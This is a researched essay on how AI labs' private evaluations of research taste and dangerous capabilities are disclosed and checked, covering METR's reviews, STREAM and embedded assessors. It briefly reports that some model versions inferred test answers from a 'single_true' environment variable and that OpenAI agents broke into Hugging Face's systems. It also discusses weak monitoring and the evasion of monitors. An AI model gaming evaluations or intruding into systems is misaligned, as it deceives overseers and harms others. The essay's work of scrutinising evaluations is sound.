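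There is some evidence that experts' opinions of proposals are a poor guide to the research that follows. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes an earlier study in which experts rated ideas from language models as more novel than those from human researchers. The models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas.

The most direct check on TASTE would be to carry out both proposals in some of the pairs and compare the results. The researchers judged each proposal as a four-month project for two fellows, so testing ten pairs would take about 13 person-years. Someone would still have to judge which results were more valuable.

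### Scoring against what happened later

It is cheaper to use research that people have already finished, and treat its later success as the answer key.

*TastyBench* (2025), by Parv Mahajan and two co-authors, compares models' judgements of papers with citation velocity, the rate at which other papers cite a piece of work. They ranked 38 papers from early 2024 about training language models with reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) by their citations per month over 15 months. Models read summaries of the core ideas and repeatedly chose between pairs of them, and these choices produced a second ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at matching the citation ranking. Even when Gemini could read the introductions and methods, which often discuss results, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.525 with the citation ranking.

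Mahajan's team concludes that these models do not have superhuman taste, but does not call them clearly worse than people, because it considers citation velocity a flawed measure. With 38 papers, two unrelated rankings would often correlate at 0.2 or 0.3 by chance, so the test could easily miss a modest ability. The test also has no human scores for comparison.

Gong and colleagues distrust citations because they take years to build up and depend partly on the journal's fame and the authors' connections. They instead use the tier of the journal that accepted a paper as the answer key, which gives quite different results. Besides management, they trained small models in seven other social sciences. The best model for each field placed between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology) of papers in the right tier, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-5.5, without this training, averaged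 30.9%.

However, untrained models did well when they only had to choose between two management pitches. GPT-5.2 picked the one from the higher-tier journal in 78.7% of 300 pairs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 76.0% before training and 84.3% after. These scores are far above any model's score on TASTE. This may be partly because the pitches came from finished papers of very different standing, whereas the TASTE proposals all came from one model and had passed the same filters.

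One of Gong's experiments also bears on the question of fashion. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 placed 46.7% of the recent management papers correctly, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent papers. Training on older papers therefore preserved about two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. This suggests that much, but not all, of what journals reward is stable over several years, although the older training set was also smaller, which may explain some of the drop. The model trained on older papers rated too many papers as exceptional, which Gong's team attributes to rising competition for space in the top journals.

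Journal tiers and citations are later outcomes, but they aren't independent of taste. A journal accepts a paper because editors and reviewers like it, and authors cite what their field is talking about. These records average out the quirks of individual judges, but they don't correct for fashions that the whole field shares. TASTE can't average out even the individual quirks, because three people supply most of its answers.

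A third possible key is what researchers chose to work on next. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature on four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers then compared these with papers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The models usually found the right problems but seldom the specific approaches that researchers took. Several of the models were small and cheap, so leading models might do better.

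*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) objects that this kind of scoring rewards a model for rediscovering the one path that research happened to take, and would give no credit to a brilliant proposal that nobody had thought of. Zhong's team anticipated this and had experts review proposals without knowing who or what had written them. The proposals that matched no human paper got the lowest ratings, so most were probably weak ideas rather than missed opportunities, although the reviewers may share the field's blind spots.

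### Newer models

The newest model in the TASTE results is Opus 5, from July 2026. Nobody seems to have published scores for the stronger models released since then, although safety researchers can apply for access to the test. Other tests of research taste include newer models, and their results depend on which part of taste they measure.

Models seem to do best when the problem is fixed and every experiment produces a score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight AI research problems, with a separate model to write the code. It measured taste by how much computing time a model's experiments needed to match the best human expert on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the expert (a factor of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5's factor fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With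 only four problems, the drop could be chance, but it suggests that some of the models' skill depends on clear feedback. TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of problem, the part of taste closest to what TASTE measures.

The evidence is less favourable when models choose among their own experiments. Kanke had six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, read seven recent papers. For each paper, a model proposed five cheap experiments and ranked them before seeing any results. Other models then carried out nearly all of the 415 experiments, and three models judged their value. The proposers' top-ranked experiments matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks did, but were not clearly better than the experiments the models had written down first. Many of the experiments were worthwhile, so these models may be better at producing good ideas than at recognising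 which are best.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, separated the choice of question from study design. They had 19 models propose studies of American politics and compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by the political economist Jim Snyder. Doctoral students and AI graders judged them without knowing which were which. Almost all the leading models from 2026 beat Snyder's papers on study design, but most still lost on the value of their questions. GPT-4 had won on study design only 9% of the time.

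The students, however, did not consistently agree about which questions were valuable. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a political question is a meaningful target, or whether people value some questions partly because a person asked them. If judges can't agree on what makes a question good, a model can't score well by agreeing with them, even if its own questions are good.

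## Developers' claims about tests outsiders cannot see

Companies often reveal much less about the tests behind their products than Baig, Joren and Benton published about TASTE, whose weaknesses readers can find for themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic called its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, "more tasteful" without naming a test of taste. OpenAI announced that its biology model had improved on LabWorkBench, a private test of laboratory know-how, but did not say how many questions the test has. Both claims may well be true, but readers can do little to check them.

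### Five levels of disclosure

Claims like these differ in how much the reader gets:

| What the developer provides | Example | What a reader can judge |
|---|---|---|
| A bare statement | Opus 4.7 is "more tasteful" | Whether it fits their own experience of the model |
| A named test and a score | LabWorkBench | Which of the tested models did better |
| A described method and an expert baseline | TroubleshootingBench | How the model compares with experts, and how much chance could matter |
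| Sample questions | LifeSciBench | Whether the questions suit the claim |
| Access for outsiders | JudgmentBench | Whether the result holds when someone else checks it |

A test can meet the requirements of one level without meeting those of the levels below it. For example, OpenAI published six LifeSciBench tasks with their criteria, but no expert baseline. Access also varies. Anyone can download JudgmentBench's data, but in other cases, outsiders may read one confidential document and need the company's permission to publish their opinion of it.

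A claim may be true even when the developer discloses little to support it, but readers then have to rely on their trust in the company or on other evidence about the same model.

### "More tasteful"

Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 was "more tasteful and creative when completing professional tasks" and that it produced better interfaces, slides and documents. In Axios' *AI's taste test*, a spokesperson said "more tasteful" means that the model's work comes closer to what an experienced practitioner in the field would consider great.

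By that definition, taste is a form of collective tacit knowledge. Anthropic could test its claim by asking designers to pick the better of two sets of slides, one from Opus 4.7 and one from its predecessor, Opus 4.6, without knowing which was which. If they chose Opus 4.7's slides 60% of the time, about 100 independent comparisons would put the result two standard errors above chance. A 55% preference would need about 400. Anthropic may have run a similar test, but its announcement doesn't mention one.

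The announcement offers some related evidence. Opus 4.7 had the best score on Finance Agent, a test of financial analysis, and on GDPval-AA, a test of office work. In Anthropic's own testing, it was also a better finance analyst than Opus 4.6, with "more professional presentations". That result is the closest to the claim about taste, but Anthropic gives no figure for it and doesn't identify the judges. The GDPval-AA result is more credible because a third party ran the test. However, Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.7 is substantially better at following instructions, which could raise a score on office work without any improvement in taste.

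Anthropic also mentions strong feedback from early testers, but companies choose which feedback to publish. The comparison with Opus 4.6 may have been easy to win. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that users had been complaining for weeks that the older model had got worse.

The word "taste" is ambiguous. Hunter Walk, an investor, told Axios that it had lost all meaning. When the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen says that AI lacks taste, he means that it can't yet pick the best companies to invest in, not that it can't make attractive slides.

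Anthropic has also used "taste" in more than one sense. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for February, published two months before the launch, assesses whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. In it, staff who had worked with Opus 4.6 said the model had "raw power" but lacked taste. They were discussing whether it could replace a junior researcher, so they presumably meant judgement about research and code. Better slides from Opus 4.7 wouldn't show that Anthropic had fixed this. Anthropic's interests also differ between the two documents, since reporting a lack of taste supports the argument that a model is safe and claiming good taste helps to sell it.

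### LabWorkBench and the "uncontaminated" argument

OpenAI introduced LabWorkBench with a 2026 update to GPT-Rosalind. In the test, models predict how a change to a real laboratory protocol would affect the result. A scientist might want to know this when fixing a failed experiment or improving one that works. GPT-Rosalind scored 63.2%, and GPT-5.5, the general model that its coding and tool-use abilities come from, scored 55.8%. OpenAI gives no sample question or expert baseline and doesn't describe how answers were marked.

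Without a baseline, GPT-Rosalind's score of 63.2% could be excellent or poor. OpenAI has two unpublished safety tests with thresholds taken from experts' results, one at 36.4% and the other at 80%. GPT-Rosalind's score would be well above the first threshold and well below the second.

The 7.4-point lead is also hard to interpret. If each question is simply right or wrong, and the two models' results are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

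√((0.632 × 0.368 + 0.558 × 0.442) ÷ n)

If the test has 60 questions, like the Gryphon set, the standard error of the lead is 8.9 points, so the lead could easily be chance. With 156 questions, like TroubleshootingBench, the standard error is 5.5 points. The test would need about 350 questions for the lead to reach two standard errors, or somewhat fewer if the models tended to miss the same questions. OpenAI could settle this by stating the number of questions.

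OpenAI argues that the data are "proprietary and thus uncontaminated". This is a fairly good argument against the most familiar kind of contamination, because a model can't have learned the answers from the web if the laboratories never published the data. Private records are also a sensible place to look for relational tacit knowledge.

But "proprietary" describes who owns the data, not who has trained a model on it. At least three problems could remain:

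- OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind for this sort of work and may have trained it on other material from the same laboratories, or on questions in the same format. Gong's small model showed how much a model can gain from practice on similar examples, even when the test items are new.
- A private protocol may be a published one with a few changes. OpenAI had a rule against this for TroubleshootingBench but doesn't mention one for LabWorkBench.
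- Developers who try successive versions of a model on the same questions tend to keep the changes that raise the score. The score can then rise faster than the underlying skill, although nobody has trained on the questions.

All three would probably help GPT-Rosalind more than GPT-5.5, so they affect the comparison as well as the scores. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did anything improper. The announcement shows that a specialised model beat a general one on questions that OpenAI considers realistic, but not how large the real difference is or whether either model knows as much as a competent laboratory scientist.

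OpenAI disclosed far more about TroubleshootingBench, including the number of questions, the authors' qualifications and the size of the expert panel. This suggests that developers can keep a test's questions secret and still disclose other details about it.

### A survey of sixteen colleagues

In its February report, Anthropic relied on private evidence for a more important claim, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its reason was that Opus 4.6 was far from able to take over that work. The company used AI research as an early indicator for other fields.

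Anthropic's test suites no longer supported this argument very well. In one suite, models improve machine-learning code and train smaller models, and Opus 4.6 had saturated or nearly saturated most of the tasks. Another suite contains scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers have worked on. Anthropic could have ruled out that Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher if it had scored below 0.6, but it scored 0.613. The suite's designer had chosen 0.6 by judgement, so a score just above it meant only that Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule out equivalence, not that the model had reached that level.

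Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. According to Anthropic, none of them thought it more likely than not that better tools and supporting software could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. Estimates of how much it raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

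Asking colleagues is a reasonable way to learn what the test suites miss. People who have worked with a model for weeks may notice weaknesses that nobody thought to test, and they know what their employer expects of a new researcher. Epoch AI drew on the same kind of knowledge when it graded models by the standards it applies to its own staff. But Epoch's graders judged finished work, while Anthropic's staff had to predict what a model could do with tools that didn't exist yet.

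### What METR saw, accepted and could not check

METR reviewed this part of the report in March and April 2026. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists what Anthropic shared: the survey questions, details of follow-up conversations with staff, some results from monitoring the pace of research, and an internal review of the report. For an earlier review, METR also saw five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

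The survey looked weaker once METR could read the questions. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if all 16 people had put the chance of such a capability at 40%, which would not be reassuring, the result would still have been a unanimous no.

Five of the 16 had first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It chose whom to contact based on whether their answers implied higher risk, so it would probably have missed an employee who had misunderstood the question in the other direction.

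One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a no. Anthropic could accurately have reported 15 people below 50% and one without a clear answer. METR wrote a second version of its review assuming that Anthropic would correct this.

The survey's wording could also have influenced staff. They read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

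METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It found Anthropic's summaries generally consistent with the private material, some of which, such as examples of the model's mistakes, pointed towards lower risk. But METR thought the evidence in the report was not enough to establish the conclusion. METR relied substantially on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of science. Public evidence therefore provided much of the support for a claim that Anthropic had based mainly on private evidence.

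METR saw only summaries of the five follow-ups, so it couldn't fully check whether a message from a colleague had pressured anyone, though it had no reason to suspect strong pressure. Its list of materials for the review doesn't include the questions in the internal test suites. METR also lacked the expertise to investigate whether AI research gives early warning of automation in fields such as biological weapons.

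One of METR's objections is that progress could speed up massively if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction of the research. A model might therefore lack the taste to replace a researcher and still have much of the effect that Anthropic was worried about.

### When the withheld evidence is less favourable

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026. By then, recent cybersecurity incidents had led the company to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This risk has little to do with expert knowledge, but METR's review of the report's section on it is rare evidence of what a company leaves out.

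For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

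The internal version contained examples that were not in the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave the examples out, since details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. The public report isn't obviously evasive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a long appendix on monitoring, including evaluations of it and its limitations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice earlier and that had affected its assessment of chemical and biological weapons.

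A long report that includes embarrassing admissions can evidently still give too favourable a picture. In this case the unredacted text wasn't a fair sample, though readers often assume it is and treat a redaction as missing detail. One case can't show how often this happens, but security gives companies a legitimate reason to withhold their failures in particular, so it probably happens elsewhere without any intention to mislead.

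Anthropic could also decide who reviewed its August report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the authority to request an external review but had not done so. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed one section under an arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any of the text. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers report that its feedback changed none of their conclusions.

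### More access and more redactions

METR had much closer access to the evidence when it studied how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that capabilities on well-defined tasks were improving almost twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but that estimate is also very uncertain.

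Readers can see little of the evidence behind these numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

The October review drew on a single document and was published in full. The November study drew on far more, but most of its best evidence stayed private. METR learned more from the greater access, but the public's ability to check its reasoning didn't improve as much.

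METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain about it. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. According to Infobae, METR thinks this is more trust than is ideal.

The study also describes informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat system, in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor.

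On the same day, METR published its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for this danger. METR had much more private evidence than in the spring. As it had then, it accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion but had doubts about a claim that the conclusion had partly rested on.

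### Biology tests at eight developers

The best comparison across companies dates from June 2025. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for Epoch AI, examined what eight AI developers had published about testing whether their models could help people make biological weapons.

Anthropic reported ten such evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind and Meta were less thorough. As far as Ho and Berg knew, the other four developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information on whether they did this testing.

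The most common evaluations were benchmarks with fixed answers and published descriptions. Readers could understand these, but models had already saturated nearly all of them, with SecureBio's virology test the main exception. Most of the other evaluations were so opaque that readers largely had to take the companies' word for the results.

Anthropic ran a trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that baseline, or 125%. Anthropic hadn't published the range of possible scores, and if the maximum was 100%, no model could have crossed the threshold.

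Private tests also make different companies' models hard to compare. Ho and Berg could not tell how o4-mini would have done on Anthropic's trial, because OpenAI had no access to it and Anthropic tested its own models. LabWorkBench has the same limitation, since OpenAI reports results only for two of its own models.

Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They didn't consider the evaluations strong evidence that the model could help an amateur make a weapon, but the evaluations couldn't rule it out either. Weak evidence can justify a precaution, but it isn't enough to reassure people that a model is safe or to persuade a laboratory that a model is as good as an expert.

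Several of the gaps they identified have since narrowed. OpenAI's 2026 system cards give enough detail about its laboratory tests for readers to estimate the margins of error, but they omit individual experts' scores. Ho and Berg had argued that only physical trials were likely to answer people who think bench skills are the real obstacle, and Active Site has now published one. Outsiders have also gained some access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. The report states that, except where it notes otherwise, none of the four withheld information that mattered to METR's conclusions.

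But all four were already publishing something about biological risks in 2025, so their progress is not evidence that the four silent companies have become more open. Progress has also been uneven within OpenAI, as its announcement of LabWorkBench shows.

### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have four main reasons to keep tests private.

The most serious reason for withholding a test is the risk of misuse. A good question about making a virus may contain a useful hint, and the answer certainly would. Nuclear weapons are probably the extreme case. Anthropic left them out of the main analysis in its February report because access to materials is a bigger constraint than knowledge. In a footnote, Anthropic says it is working closely with the US Department of Energy to make sure it models the nuclear risk adequately, but it reports no test or result there. A realistic test of weapon design would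 be hard to publish in any form, but saying whether the work had raised any concerns would be much less sensitive.

Contamination is a good reason to keep most questions private, whatever their subject, and a company has to pay to replace any that leak. Cost can also explain a missing baseline. OpenAI may have no expert scores for LabWorkBench because it never paid experts to take the test. Readers can't tell whether a company is hiding a figure or doesn't have one.

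The dispute over METR's November study centered on commercial value. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the cause of the acceleration was commercially sensitive, and that publishing it risked giving others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the dangers worse. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

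His argument is plausible, but the same redactions would also serve Anthropic's commercial interests, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Outsiders can't tell how many redactions it would have made if safety had been its only concern.

The critics' main reply is that companies also withhold details that none of these reasons covers. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy about biological weapons is valid. They doubt that it explains every omission, because system cards often leave out things that seem harmless, such as the range of possible scores, who tried to provoke dangerous behaviour and how hard the testers worked to bring out the model's full ability. The number of questions in LabWorkBench is a similar omission, since nobody could use it to make a weapon, train a model or copy a product.

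Ho and Berg suggest incentives as another explanation. A developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to add safeguards, which cost money and annoy customers, so it has some incentive to test less thoroughly or report less. In a product announcement, it has an incentive to report its most flattering results. Readers can therefore make a rough judgment about claims they can't check by considering whether the claim benefits the developer. OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as a High biological risk is more believable than a low score would have been, because it created work for the company. The LabWorkBench result deserves less credit, because it helps to sell GPT-Rosalind. This method is imperfect, since a reputation for dangerous power can also attract customers.

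In November 2026 Anthropic itself argued for higher standards in its advice on safety evaluations, which Ryan summarises in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company recommended reporting statistical uncertainty, checking automated graders against human experts and documenting a test's set-up so that others can reproduce the result, and it warned that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The February report had given the score of 0.613 against a threshold of 0.6 without a margin of error or the number of tasks. Publishing either would have revealed nothing about the tasks themselves.

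## Checking a test without publishing it

One of OpenAI's unpublished biology tests contained a clue to its answers that nobody could have found by reading a description of the test. The test asked a model which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one did, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. OpenAI later analysed transcripts of the test and found that some intermediate versions of its models had worked it out from an environment variable (a named setting on the computer where the test ran), whose identifier included the phrase "single_true".

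Knowing that exactly one of the five proteins binds could raise a model's score substantially. If only a completely correct answer gets credit, a model that guesses at random whether each protein binds will be right about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). A model that knows exactly one binds can pick one at random and be right 20% of the time. OpenAI's threshold for concern was 30%, so a model with this clue and a little knowledge of biochemistry might have crossed it. Astra actually scored 0.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.6%, and OpenAI retired the test.

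OpenAI retired another test at the same time, and a reader could have found its main weakness from the description alone. Models designed DNA sequences, and a computer program predicted how strongly they would bind, so a model could do well by exploiting the program's mistakes.

Anyone who wants to rely on an unpublished test has five things to establish:

- The questions are sound. They test what the developer says they test, and nothing gives the answers away.
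- The answer key is right.
- The experts who wrote the questions or set the baseline were qualified.
- The model had not seen the test.
- The developer computed the score as stated.

Publishing a test in full would let anyone check its questions and answer key. OpenAI checked SEC-bench Pro, a public cybersecurity test, and found that the grading program could not reliably identify which software flaw an answer had exploited. It improved the program and told the test's maintainer. But publishing a test also risks contamination and misuse. The proposals below try to get some of the benefits of publication without these risks.

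### STREAM: a standard for describing tests

The cheapest proposal is for developers to describe their tests properly. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Example of what a report should state |
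|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
| Construction and grading | How many questions there are and how the authors checked them |
| Elicitation (getting the model to do its best) | Which safeguards were switched on during the test |
| The model's performance | The margin of error and the number of runs |
| Baseline | Who the human experts were and how the testers recruited them |
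| Interpretation | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so no more than 23 apply to any one test.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had worked on STREAM, then applied it to reports on leading models from the spring of 2025, written before the standard existed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) records whether each report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. The companies were given a chance to object. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA Open-Ended, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19.

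The developers could have done much better by copying one another. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were each met, fully or partly, by at least one report for at least one test. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and fully describing how the testers prompted the model.

Details like these can change what a result means. OpenAI gave o3 and the older o1 an easier version of SecureBio's virology test, in which the model picks a single answer, and reported that both scored 59%. On the version SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the easier version had probably hidden a real improvement.

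Outsiders can sometimes find a missing expert baseline themselves. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) points out that OpenAI gave no expert baseline for one of the tests it ran on o1-preview. The test's creators had published one. Experts using Google scored about 79%, and o1-preview did about as well. Outsiders could not have done this for the Gryphon set, because only OpenAI can publish that set's baseline.

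For a private test, the most useful missing detail was probably an example question. In its report, Anthropic described 33 questions about biological weapons but showed none of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions called for recalling facts or for planning. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the dangerous details blacked out, which would do little to contaminate the rest.

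STREAM helps most with the experts' qualifications and how the developer computed the score, as long as the developer describes them honestly. It can't establish that the questions are sound or the answer key is right, and McCaslin and colleagues state that it covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A report on the protein-binding test could have met every criterion without anyone noticing the environment variable.

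If a detail is too sensitive to publish, STREAM allows the developer to show it to an independent third party and publish a statement from them. This could cover more of the list, depending on how much the third party sees and how closely they examine it.

### Access on application

Some test owners let selected people see the whole test. Baig and colleagues share TASTE with AI safety researchers who fill in a form. This allows a much better check than a description does, because a researcher with access can read all 92 pairs of proposals, look for flawed questions, dispute the answers and rerun a model to check its score.

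Each copy also makes a leak more likely. If every copy had a 1% chance of ending up in somebody's training data, 50 copies would give a 39% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Who gets access matters too, since other AI safety researchers may share any fashions that influenced TASTE's answers. A scientist from another field might be better at spotting those fashions, though worse at judging the proposals.

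SecureBio owns its virology test and lets developers run it themselves. All three companies in Reed's comparison ran some version of it. SecureBio also runs its tests on unreleased models. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions.

This arrangement gives readers two measurements of the same thing. In OpenAI's own run of the virology test, Astra answered 55.78% of the questions correctly, and the adjustment for refusals added another 7.33 points. SecureBio reports 57.8%, but leaves out the questions that the model refused. Treating OpenAI's figures the same way gives:

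55.78 ÷ (100 − 7.33) = 60.2%

The two results are 2.4 points apart, although SecureBio tested a pre-release version. This is good evidence that OpenAI computed the score as stated, but it doesn't show that the answer key is right, because both organisations used the same one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested the models from outside. For example, OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it had given early versions of o3 to groups including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

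Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a new arrangement in which evaluators can see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It presents this as a way to be accountable without publishing sensitive details.

According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may object to a redaction in public without revealing the redacted material.

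With that much access, METR could in principle check everything on the list. Its staff could read a test's questions and answer key, ask who the experts were, look for the questions in the training data and recalculate the score. But METR's role is to assess catastrophic risk, and it may never spend much time on one biology test.

SecureBio is better qualified to check such a test, but it has much less access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

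OpenAI named its assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Each has a different job:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
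| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Transluce is the only one of the four whose main task is to check tests, and those tests are about behaviour such as deception and manipulation. None of the announced assessments covers OpenAI's troubleshooting tests or LabWorkBench, so readers will still have to rely on OpenAI's own account of those.

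The terms also limit what readers will learn. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve the staff involved and can request redactions, and that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. But Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which access requests OpenAI declined. The OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will receive the full version of the findings.

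Under terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could matter if, for example, an engineer mentioned a hidden flaw in a test, such as a variable name that gave away the answers. Before publishing this, Apollo would have to find the variable itself or get OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits on its work an essential part of the agreement.

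Critics think OpenAI kept too much control. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company can often approve the assessors' staff and choose which employees they talk to, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilots fall short of the promise but is glad they are happening, since OpenAI agreed to them voluntarily. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. That makes sense for a security hole, but if the problem is a flawed test, the published report should give both the original and corrected scores so readers can see how much the flaw mattered.

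Letting reviewers examine whatever they want may not be enough, because somebody has to read the transcripts. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Three outside researchers investigated, with six days on site in total. According to Mother Jones, there was so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An agent told to search for "single_true" might well find it in a transcript, but the reviewers would first have to think of looking for it.

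### Publishing retired questions

After a developer stops using a test, it could publish the questions and answer key, since contamination would no longer matter much. Anyone could then look for bad questions and wrong answers. Their findings would come too late for decisions based on the test, but they would show how far to trust the old scores, and perhaps the same developer's next test.

If OpenAI retires its two tests of laboratory know-how, publishing most of the Gryphon questions would probably be unwise, given their subject. But some of TroubleshootingBench's protocols come from genetics and protein engineering and may be harmless.

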